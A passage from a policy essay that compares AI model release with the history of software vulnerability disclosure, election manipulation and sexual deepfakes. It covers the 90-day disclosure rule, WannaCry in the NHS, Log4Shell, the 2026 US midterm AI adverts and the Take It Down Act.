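In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to estimate how publishing a flaw changed the time a vendor took to release a patch. They found that disclosure made vendors 137 per cent more likely to patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also fixed severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than companies that kept their code private. Flaws were not published at random, so some of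 the difference may come from the kinds of flaw that became public early. Still, the result supports what the Bugtraq researchers had said about vendors.

Bilge and Dumitras, who worked at the antivirus company Symantec, studied attackers using data from 11 million computers around the world. One set of records listed program files that users had downloaded, and another listed the malicious files that Symantec's software had detected. They took files known to exploit a published flaw and searched the download records for earlier copies. If a copy had appeared before the flaw became public, attackers had been using the flaw in secret, which is called a zero-day attack.

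The study found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the flaws were made public, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to these "zero-day" attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average, and for 15 of the flaws they reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers studied. After publication, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, as criminals copied a method that a few attackers had been using on chosen targets and used it much more widely.

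That range is uncertain because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before publication and antivirus detections afterwards, which are not quite the same thing. They also studied only flaws that attackers already knew about before publication, and their method missed many attacks that came through websites or documents. But even if the largest figures are far too high, attacks increased a great deal after publication.

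A rough calculation compares the two effects. Suppose a vendor would take 60 days to patch a secret flaw and 31 days to patch a public one. Publication then reduces the number of attacks before the patch only if it multiplies daily attacks by less than 60/31, or about 1.9. A doubling, the bottom of Bilge and Dumitras's range, would slightly more than cancel the benefit of the faster patch. A hundredfold increase would mean about fifty times as many attacks before the patch as if the flaw had stayed secret.

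The calculation leaves out some benefits of publication. Without the pressure it creates, a vendor might take years to issue a patch, or never issue one. Users who know about a flaw can switch off the affected feature while they wait. Attackers who already knew about the flaw also lose the advantage of secrecy. According to Bilge and Dumitras, some buyers of secret exploits even paid in instalments that depended on the flaw remaining unpatched. Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether disclosure made software safer overall. Taken together, though, the evidence gives little support to publishing a flaw before its vendor has had a chance to fix it.

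### The 90-day rule

A disclosure deadline can keep most of the pressure on vendors while giving attackers less of a head start than immediate disclosure would. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu, models a public body that decides how long a flaw stays secret and a vendor that decides when to release a patch. Left alone, the vendor typically patches later than would be best for society, because its customers bear much of the damage. Shortening the period of secrecy makes the vendor patch sooner.

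Project Zero, a Google team founded in 2014 to find flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known disclosure deadline. It reports a flaw privately to the vendor and publishes the details after 90 days, even if the vendor has not fixed it. If the vendor releases a patch within the 90 days, the team now waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install it (Paganini, 2021, *Google Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure policy moving to a “90+30” model*).

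Even this is often too short. In a July post for Project Zero, Willis (2025) explained that a chip maker may finish a repair long before phone makers build it into their own updates, and users are safe only once they install those updates. Project Zero therefore began a trial in which it announces, about a week after reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. It withholds anything that would help an attacker find the flaw. Any fair test of iterative deployment must compare it with an approach that warns defenders while telling attackers very little, and this trial comes close to such an approach.

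The 90-day deadline was still in use in November 2026. Google Project Zero's public tracker, *Reporting Transparency*, listed flaws reported to Apple on October 30 with a deadline of January 28, 2027. But AI was straining the system. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), a maintainer who coordinates flaw reports for large open-source projects, described processes "bursting at the seams" with reports. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* argued that the safe interval after a patch had effectively disappeared.

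### WannaCry

The worst damage from a software flaw can come after the vendor has released a patch. On March 14, 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. The US National Security Agency had built a tool to exploit the flaw, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published that tool on April 14. Fifty-nine days after the patch, on May 12, criminals used the tool to spread WannaCry, a worm that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

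According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), on March 17 and again on April 28, NHS Digital, the IT agency of England's National Health Service (NHS), told hospitals to install the patch. WannaCry still disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run England's hospitals and other services. It locked 34 of these trusts and 595 family doctors' practices out of devices. The other 46 trusts shut down systems as a precaution or lost access to shared records. NHS England estimated that hospitals cancelled more than 19,000 appointments, and it identified at least 139 urgent cancer referrals among them. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient. The disruption would have been greater if a security researcher had not found a way to stop the worm that evening.

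Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available since March. About 5 per cent of NHS computers and equipment still used Windows XP. Microsoft no longer supported XP and released a patch for it only after the attack. Some of those XP systems were inside MRI scanners that hospital staff could not update themselves. But trusts could also have protected their systems by configuring their firewalls properly.

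The larger failure was in management. NHS Digital could not order a trust to act, and the Department of Health had no formal way to know which trusts had followed its advice. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none passed.

The WannaCry attack prompted changes that the alerts had not. On the same day, NHS England and NHS Digital set up a system for checking compliance and demanded answers by midnight. By Sunday evening, 44 per cent of family doctors' practices had the necessary patches. WannaCry is evidence that harm can prompt institutions to act when warnings fail, and that a warning might have been enough if someone had been responsible for checking whether hospitals acted on it.

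### Log4Shell and the systems nobody updates

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record their activity. A feature that volunteers added in 2013 let an attacker take over a server by sending it a specially written line of text, for instance through a login form, which Log4j then recorded. This flaw, Log4Shell, was extremely easy to exploit, and thousands of software packages contained it.

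According to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw on November 24, 2021. The volunteers who maintain Log4j were still preparing an official release when a Chinese security company posted about the flaw on December 9, so they released it early, the next day. One technology company saw a surge in scanning for vulnerable systems within two hours of publication. Five days later the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second, though researchers' scans were hard to tell apart from criminals'.

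Few organisations knew where they had Log4j, because it came inside other companies' products. One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from the flaw. The US Cyber Safety Review Board found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, but it had no reliable overall count, and many organisations did not collect the information. It expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

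Download figures give a rough idea of how protection spread. ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable* reported that nearly half of Log4j downloads in early 2022 were still of vulnerable versions. By 2025 the share was about 13 per cent of nearly 300 million downloads, according to *Log4j in 2025* (2025) by Sonatype, which sells software security tools and runs the main public library of Java components. ITPro's *A concerning number of Log4j downloads are still vulnerable four years on* listed ten countries with shares from 8 to 29 per cent, India's being the highest. These figures do not show how many computers were exposed, because one automated system can download the same file many times and some developers have good reasons to need an old version. Still, a patched version was already available to everyone who chose a vulnerable one in 2025.

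### The case for resilience over restriction

OpenAI concludes from the history of cybersecurity that society needs a similar set of defences for AI. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that governments should focus on resilience and be very reluctant to restrict which models companies can release.

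Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is automated flaw-finding. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until something breaks. A symbolic execution engine works out mathematically which inputs would send a program down each of its possible paths. For years, such tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download the tools. Kapoor and Narayanan say that defenders gained more from them than attackers did, because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing and money to use the tools well. They ask why language models should need exceptional treatment if society absorbed that change without restricting the tools.

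Like Toner, they argue that restrictions on AI would have to become more intrusive as capabilities spread. Nuclear controls depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no such bottleneck, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A society that had relied on restrictions would be badly prepared when those failed. They still accept milder measures, such as voluntary tests before release, which could give defenders more time.

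Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the earlier transition was "not smooth or painless". For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Government action might plausibly have reduced the harm. They also expect AI-assisted attacks to pose a real risk to schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. They doubt that the US government is good at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires.

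WannaCry makes that last doubt more serious. Fuzzers helped software companies find flaws before criminals did, but they didn't protect a hospital that hadn't installed the resulting patches. The cybersecurity example is also weak evidence on whether release causes adaptation. It suggests that a society can live with freely available tools once defenders have the staff and money to use them, but it leaves open whether those tools would have done less damage, or produced the same defences, if defenders had received them first.

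### The dates for software attacks

| Date | Internet attacks in general | WannaCry in the NHS | Log4Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public availability | 1988 on research networks; mid-1990s for the wider public | April 14, 2017, when the attack tool became public | December 9, 2021 |
| First documented harm | November 1988 for the first large outbreak | May 12, 2017 | December 2021 |
| First dedicated defence | Late 1988, with CERT/CC | March 14, 2017 | December 10, 2021 |
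| Defence reaching most of those exposed | About 2004, as automatic updates spread | After May 14, 2017, for family doctors' practices | Probably 2022, judging by downloads |
| Measured fall in harm | Unknown | After May 12, 2017, for this outbreak | Unknown |

The response lag was weeks in 1988 and about a day for Log4Shell. For WannaCry it was negative, because the response came before the attack. The coverage lag for the field as a whole was about sixteen years, from 1988 to 2004. The 2004 date is an estimate for ordinary Windows users, and it would be later for hospitals and factories.

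Nobody has measured harm from software flaws consistently enough to fill in the last date for the field. Losses that Americans report to the FBI have grown, but they include many kinds of fraud, and far more of life now happens online. Rising prices for flaws are some indirect evidence that the most popular products have become harder to attack, though greater demand could also explain part of the rise. Google offered up to $60,000 for an attack on its Chrome browser in 2012, while Apple raised its top reward to $2 million in 2025. OpenAI's statement that cybersecurity reduced risk to "a level society could live with" may be true, but it describes what people came to tolerate and does not establish that harm fell.

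### Where the comparison with AI holds

Cybersecurity supports the argument for exposure in one important respect. In each of three cases, an attack prompted more action than an earlier warning had. CERT/CC was created after an outbreak, Microsoft changed its approach to security after damaging worms, and the NHS began checking its patches on the day of WannaCry.

Patching, the defence that worked best, however, has no equivalent for many AI harms. A patch completely removes a flaw from every computer that installs it, and copying it costs almost nothing. There is no similar fix for a parent who might be fooled by a cloned voice on the phone. The comparison is much closer when the AI harm is an attack on software, because the same patches protect people whether a person or an AI found the flaw.

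Publishing a flaw also differs from releasing a model because the flaw already exists. Attackers may already have been using it, as they had in all 18 of Bilge and Dumitras's cases, usually for months. When they have, secrecy mainly keeps defenders from learning about the flaw. A new AI model may give attackers capabilities they would otherwise lack, at least until a rival releases a model as good.

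After years of argument, most of the people who built modern cybersecurity came to accept reporting a flaw privately, allowing a fixed period for repairs, and then publishing the details. An AI developer that followed the same practice would tell the organisations most at risk what a new model could do, give them a set time to prepare, and only then release it to everyone.

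## Election manipulation, from troll accounts to AI-made fakes

After Russia's social media campaign around the 2016 US presidential election, governments, companies and universities built defences against election manipulation. Many of these closed or shrank in 2024 and 2025, whereas software companies kept most of their defences against worms and hackers. Election manipulation is therefore a test of whether adaptation lasts. Many experts also expected AI-made fakes to deceive voters in 2024, but that prediction mostly failed, and researchers found little sign that the fakes changed any election result.

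### The Russian campaign of 2016

The Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company closely linked to the Russian government, began targeting Americans in 2014. Its employees posed as Americans on Facebook, Twitter and other platforms, and wrote about race, religion, guns and later the candidates in the 2016 presidential election. In September 2014, accounts tied to the agency spread a false report of an explosion at a chemical plant in Louisiana. The journalist Adrian Chen traced the hoax to the agency in the New York Times Magazine in June 2015, but the platforms did little. US intelligence agencies described the agency's role in a public report in January 2017. Facebook disclosed its first findings in September 2017, about three years after the campaign began and ten months after the election.

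Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users might have seen Russian content over two years. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) estimated that at least 32 million Twitter users in the United States were potentially exposed. They also surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users repeatedly during the election campaign and matched each person's answers to the posts in their timeline.

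One per cent of these users accounted for 70 per cent of all exposures to the Russian accounts. In the last month of the campaign, the average user received about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the posts went mainly to people who already favoured Donald Trump. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

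This is good evidence against a large effect on Twitter users, but it can't rule out a small one. Trump won the election by about 78,000 votes in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, out of nearly 14 million, and a survey of 1,496 people was too small to detect a shift of that size. The study also left out Facebook and the emails that Russian military intelligence stole from Democrats and leaked.

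Other research on the Russian accounts is mixed. Bail and colleagues studied 1,239 Twitter users and found no evidence that the accounts changed opinions or voting decisions, but their data came from a single month a year after the election. *Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact* (2020) covered more people over a longer period and reported that users behaved differently after contact with the accounts, but people who were already becoming more political may have been more likely to come across them.

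### Defences that did not last

Several institutions set up teams to find and expose such campaigns. Most of the American ones have since closed or lost staff.

| Defence | Started | Closed or cut |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's partnership with outside fact-checkers | December 2016 | April 2025, in the United States |
| Global Engagement Center, a State Department unit | 2016, with a mandate to counter foreign states' propaganda from that December | December 2024; its successor closed in April 2025 |
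| FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | Autumn 2017 | February 2025 |
| Election disinformation work at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 2018 | February 2025, when CISA put staff on leave |
| Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre | June 2019 | June 2024, by which time it had lost most of its staff |
| EU's Digital Services Act | November 2022; August 2023 for the largest platforms | Still in force |

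Political opposition explains many of the American closures. Republicans accused officials and researchers of pressing platforms to censor conservatives, and a House committee demanded the researchers' records. In June 2024 the Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit that made a similar accusation, ruling that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. When Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company Meta, announced that the company would end its fact-checking in the United States, he called the fact-checkers "too politically biased". By May 2026, Meta and X (formerly Twitter) were labelling some AI-made content but relying on notes from users instead of professional fact-checkers, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026).

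Spam filters survived partly because almost nobody wants spam. Defences against political falsehood depend on lasting agreement about who may judge what is false, and Americans had no such agreement. Companies also had less reason to pay for these defences, because a social network loses little by ending a fact-checking contract, while an email provider that stopped filtering spam would quickly lose customers.

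The European law has lasted longer. A statute with penalties is harder to undo than a task force that one official can disband by memo. The law requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, and the European Commission can fine those that don't. The Commission opened a case against TikTok in December 2024, after Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election over suspected manipulation, much of it on TikTok. The law had applied to the largest platforms for more than a year before the annulment, but it did not prevent this serious failure.

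Even at their height, these defences protected some countries much better than others. Documents that the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen released in 2021 showed that the company devoted 87 per cent of the time it budgeted for classifying misinformation to the United States, although North Americans made up about 10 per cent of its daily users. Facebook said the figures were incomplete and left out its outside fact-checkers.

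### Warnings about deepfakes and the 2024 elections

Warnings about AI-made fakes began long before anyone had a clear case of one affecting an election. In April 2018, BuzzFeed published a fake video of Barack Obama, voiced by the comedian Jordan Peele, to warn of fakes to come. The release of new text generators in 2019 and 2023 raised similar fears, and in January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk.

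Kapoor and Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientists who favour resilience over restriction, checked these fears in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They examined all 78 cases that the magazine WIRED had collected from elections around the world in 2024 and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a candidate in California who had lost his voice openly used a clone of it to talk to voters.

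They estimated that making something similar without AI, by hiring a video editor or voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the 39 deceptive cases. Simple edits, or "cheap fakes", were also far more common than AI-made fakes. One Indian video cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, which catalogued false claims in the American campaign, found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI-made ones.

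Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that demand limits political misinformation more than supply does. People look for claims that fit what they already believe, and crude fakes are enough for them. People who disagree with a claim are hard to convince even with a good fake. WIRED's list of cases was probably incomplete, but the German Marshall Fund, which started collecting earlier, counted only 133.

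The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, reached a similar conclusion. By May 2024 its researchers had found AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections held or due since January 2023, according to King's College London. They later identified 27 AI-made items that went viral during that summer's European elections, VICE reported. The American campaign had far more, though still a moderate amount, according to a summary of the institute's final report by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. In evidence to the British Parliament, the institute said the fakes lacked impact because false statements by politicians and influencers greatly outnumbered them, and because the people who saw them often agreed with them already.

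In a British survey described by Calcalist, 94.3 per cent of people were somewhat or very concerned about deepfakes, but only 5.7 per cent said they had come across a political one. The exposure figure leaves out anyone who saw a political deepfake and believed it was real.

### The New Hampshire robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. A political consultant, Steve Kramer, had hired a New Orleans magician to make the recording, which took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact.

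The FCC announced its ruling on February 8, eighteen days after the calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 already restricted calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent, and the FCC ruled that a cloned voice counts as artificial. The FCC could act quickly because it did not need a new law from Congress and had authority over the whole problem by itself. It had also been studying AI-generated calls since November 2023, and hardly anyone had an interest in defending calls that faked the president's voice.

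The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from, which would have been an offence even if he had hired a human impersonator. A phone company that carried the calls paid $1 million. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. PolitiFact noted that the robocall stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The fast response may have deterred imitators, or others may have seen little to gain from such a call.

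### State laws and the courts

State legislators had started earlier, in 2019, when Texas made it a crime to create and distribute a deepfake video meant to influence an election within 30 days of the vote. California passed its own law weeks later, and by late 2025, 28 states had laws on political deepfakes. Legislators passed the first of these laws in response to warnings and demonstrations of the technology, since no deepfake had yet clearly damaged an American election.

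California's later laws followed a real incident, but a federal judge struck them down. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign advert with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, and Elon Musk shared it. That September California passed two laws. One banned distributing deceptive election content, and the other required large platforms to remove or label it. Kohls sued, and about two weeks after the governor signed the laws, Judge John Mendez blocked most of the distribution ban, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 he ruled against both laws, finding that the ban violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and that the requirement on platforms conflicted with the federal law that shields them from liability for users' posts. Kohls also challenged a Minnesota law, but in January 2025 a judge there refused to suspend it, mainly on procedural grounds.

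These cases show why the FCC's speed is hard to repeat. The agency regulated a type of phone call that had required consent since 1991, regardless of what the caller said. A law against deceptive political videos has to distinguish lies from satire, and American courts give political speech their strongest protection.

### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI far more openly in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified at least $19.7 million of spending on AI-made or AI-enhanced adverts by late May (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). By October it had counted 220 adverts and more than $137 million in spending, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026). After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads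 in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the total at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and reported that 90 per cent of the adverts came from Republican-affiliated groups.

The Wesleyan Media Project counts adverts that carry an AI disclaimer, that news media or an advertising tracker have reported as using AI, or that its own staff have checked. It therefore misses AI use that nobody notices. Closer attention in 2026 may account for some of the increase, but it could hardly account for a rise of that size.

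James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the most frequent targets. His opponent, Ken Paxton, ran a realistic advert in which an AI-made Talarico delivered some of the candidate's most controversial statements, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). A group called Citizens for Sanity invented scenes, including one in which, according to PolitiFact, a lifelike Talarico said that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist".

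Texas was the first state to legislate, but its law covers only the last 30 days of state races, as Common Dreams pointed out, so it did not protect a candidate for the US Senate. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a bill to require disclosure in political adverts passed the Texas House in 2025 but stalled in the state Senate. No federal rule limited AI in political messages either. In May, 48 per cent of the adverts the Wesleyan Media Project had found carried an AI disclaimer. By October, more than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos had none, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), although the two counts may have covered different videos.

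Talarico won. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) connected the adverts with heavy Republican losses across the country. Talarico's win does not prove that the adverts had no effect, because he might have won by more without them. But the results did not show a large advantage for the party that bought most of them. The adverts may even have put some voters off, as FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* argued before the vote.

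AI companies took over some of the work that platforms and agencies had dropped. Newton (2026), in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*, described them as reviving an old playbook, since Facebook had opened an election war room in 2018. Their products still had obvious weaknesses. Researchers at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, wrote that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even their own.

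Foreign campaigns continued too. On October 8 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian operation, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. Some of the operation's claims spread widely enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranian operation's AI-written comments on social media drew little attention.

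To reach an audience, the Internet Research Agency had to build its own following, whereas the Iranian operators used the existing readership of real news outlets. OpenAI's discovery of the Iranian operators is an example of developer learning, and it depended on their choosing ChatGPT over an open-weight model.

### Persuasion by conversation

Besides making fake videos, AI can try to influence voters by arguing with them individually. Two studies from 2026 suggest that this works well in some settings and hardly at all in others.

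*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result suggests that AI can change what people do as well as what they tell a researcher.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 participants in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

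The 21-point result counts against part of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, because they expected people to be very hard to convince of things they disagreed with. But their argument was about false claims, and an opinion on economic policy may be easier to change than a vote. The 1-point result helps explain why large effects have not appeared outside experiments. Most people who use a chatbot want help with something other than politics, so the subject comes up only occasionally. A campaign that wants the larger effect must first get voters to talk about politics with its software.

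Deepfakes seem to be no more persuasive than real recordings. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reported a Utah Valley University study in which the two influenced opinion about as much. A campaign can already use real footage, so a fake is most useful when no damaging real footage exists.

### Why the harm looked smaller than predicted

Successful adaptation could explain why AI fakes did not visibly change election results in 2024. Google and OpenAI restricted what their chatbots would say about the election, and regulators responded to the New Hampshire robocall with a quick ruling and a fine. But these measures did not stop fakes made without AI, which were much more common and did not visibly change results either. If the defences had been preventing serious harm, that harm should have grown after institutions cut them and campaigns began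 spending heavily on AI. No such growth was apparent within a month of the midterms, although careful studies will take longer.

The evidence better supports the view that forecasters overstated the threat to election results. They expected more deception once it cost less to produce, but political lies were already cheap to produce, and getting undecided voters to see and believe them remained difficult. This could change if campaigns find a way to hold persuasive conversations with millions of voters.

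Some kinds of harm would not show up in vote counts. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted by Axios, said that people who consume more artificial media may become less able to tell what is true and may also care less. Deepfakes can deepen hostility between parties without changing anyone's vote, and they make it easier for politicians to dismiss real recordings as fake. The Russian campaign of 2016 also aimed to do this kind of harm. According to official findings quoted in *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020), pro-Kremlin bloggers expected Hillary Clinton to win and prepared a hashtag, #DemocracyRIP, to discredit the result.

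Loss of trust is hard to attribute to any one cause. Americans' trust in institutions was falling before these tools existed, and *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper on AI and elections, warns that alarm about AI could itself reduce trust in democracy. Researchers have also lost some of their means of studying the problem. The Stanford centre has declined, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to track how posts spread on Facebook. If a society cuts its defences and its monitoring together, it may not find out whether it still needed the defences.

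### The dates for election manipulation

| Date | Foreign campaigns on social media | AI-made election fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Public availability | Mid-2000s, as the major platforms emerged | January 2018 for free face-swapping software; January 2023 for cheap voice cloning |
| First documented harm | September 2014, with the Louisiana hoax | September 2023, with a faked recording of a Slovak party leader two days before an election |
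| First dedicated defence | December 2016 in the United States, with the Global Engagement Center's wider mandate | September 2019, when the Texas law took effect |
| Defence reaching most of those exposed | Perhaps 2018, through the largest platforms' own teams; weaker since | Not yet |
| Measured fall in harm | Unknown | Unknown |

The response to foreign campaigns came a little over two years after the Louisiana hoax. For AI-made fakes, Texas passed a law four years before the first documented harm. But seven years after that law took effect, most American voters still had no working protection from undisclosed fakes.

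Public release seems to have contributed little to defences against election manipulation. Warnings were enough to prompt the first state laws, and the FCC opened its inquiry before the robocall. Release probably influenced campaigns more. In 2024, according to The American Prospect (2026), campaign staff feared a public backlash if they used tools unfamiliar to most voters. Two years later that restraint had largely gone, probably in part because more people had become familiar with AI.

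## Sexual deepfakes

AI-made fakes of politicians had little visible effect on elections, but sexual deepfakes hurt people as soon as the technology appeared. Unlike a political fake, which works only if voters believe it, a sexual deepfake can humiliate the person it shows even when every viewer knows it is fake. Teaching the public to recognise deepfakes therefore does little for victims, who need someone to stop people from making the images or to get the images taken down quickly.

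Platforms and legislators have known about sexual deepfake abuse since late 2017. Eight years later, the social network X still gave its users a tool that produced millions of sexualised images of women and children.

### From actresses to classmates

In late 2017 a Reddit user named "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos altered to show the faces of famous actresses, and the news site Motherboard reported on them that December. The software needed hundreds of pictures of each face. It used them to learn a shared code for pose and expression, plus a separate decoder to draw each person. To make a fake, the user converted the performer's face into this code, frame by frame, and used the actress's decoder to draw her face with the same expression.

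In January 2018 a free app let people make sexual deepfakes without programming. Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in February, but a website called MrDeepfakes opened a week later and became one of the main places to share the videos (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*). In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online. It classed 96 per cent of them as pornographic, although public debate at the time was mostly about fake videos of politicians. The victims on the pornographic sites it studied were all women.

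The need for hundreds of pictures at first protected most people outside public life. Then, in June 2019, an app called DeepNude turned a single photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude, which made anyone with a photograph on social media a possible target. Its maker withdrew it within days of the first press reports, but users already had copies. A year later, Deeptrace, by then called Sensity, found that people using a similar tool on the messaging app Telegram had publicly shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women.

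In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model with a filter against sexual images that users could switch off with a small change to the code. OpenAI ran DALL-E 2, released the same year, on its own servers, where it blocked sexual requests and at first did not let users upload pictures of real faces. Stability AI learned from its release and removed much of the nudity from the training data for the next version, but it could not change the copies people had already downloaded, and many users kept the old version. By 2025 researchers at Oxford had found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models that users had trained to depict particular people. About 96 per cent of those people were women, and the variants had been downloaded nearly 15 million times.

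### The cases that moved legislators

Virginia acted first, in July 2019, by extending its law against sharing sexual images without consent to cover fakes. That October, California gave victims a right to sue. By 2023, 48 states had some law on intimate images, but many of these laws predated deepfakes, and Congress repeatedly failed to pass a national law.

Cases in schools brought more pressure. In September 2023, more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo learned that boys had used an undressing app on their photographs. A few weeks later, a classmate did the same to Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, and several of her friends. The images stayed on Snapchat for about nine months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company. Cruz then sponsored the bill that became the Take It Down Act.

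X and U.S. senators responded much faster to sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift. In January 2024, one post of the images on X drew about 47 million views before X removed it some 17 hours later. X also blocked searches for her name for a few days. Within a week, senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people who make or share such images. The Senate passed it that July, but the House did not vote on it.

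In August 2024 South Koreans learned of Telegram groups that sorted sexual deepfakes by the victim's school or university. One channel had about 220,000 members. South Korea had outlawed making sexual deepfakes for distribution in 2020, so the groups had grown under one of the world's earliest national bans. In September 2024 the National Assembly also made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes. Police recorded about 1,200 cases that year, up from 180 in 2023, although the publicity will have brought more victims forward. About 80 per cent of the suspects they identified were teenagers.

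### The Take It Down Act

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on May 19, 2025. Its criminal provisions, which took effect immediately, make it a federal offence to knowingly publish an intimate image, real or computer-made, of an identifiable person without consent, or to threaten to do so. The maximum sentence for publication is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. For adult victims, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. The Act does not criminalize making a fake of an adult and keeping it private.

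Platforms had a year to prepare for the rest. Since May 19, 2026, removal has worked like this:

1. The victim, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image, gives contact details and states in good faith that the victim did not consent to publication.
2. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.
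3. If the platform does not comply, the victim can complain to the FTC, the consumer protection agency, which can seek civil penalties of $53,088 per violation.

The duty falls on websites, apps and other services that provide a forum for user content, as Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains. It doesn't cover email. The 48 hours start only when the platform receives a valid request, so the victim must first find the image. Even then, an image can spread widely before the deadline. X took down the most-viewed Swift post in well under half that time.

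Civil liberties groups objected to the removal duty for a different reason, that it could suppress lawful speech. According to Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, the Act does not penalise false requests or give users a way to appeal, and it protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told Indicator, in *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, that this creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" approach. She worried that people would use the law against trans people, sex workers and political speech. Platforms that check requests less carefully may protect victims faster, so the same rule that helps victims also puts free speech at risk.

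### Britain and other countries

Other countries drew the line in different places.

| Jurisdiction | Sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult | Making one | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal law) | Crime since May 2025 | No general ban | Within 48 hours of a valid request, since May 2026 |
| England and Wales | Crime since January 2024 | Crime since February 2026 | Platforms must limit the risk and remove images swiftly, since March 2025 |
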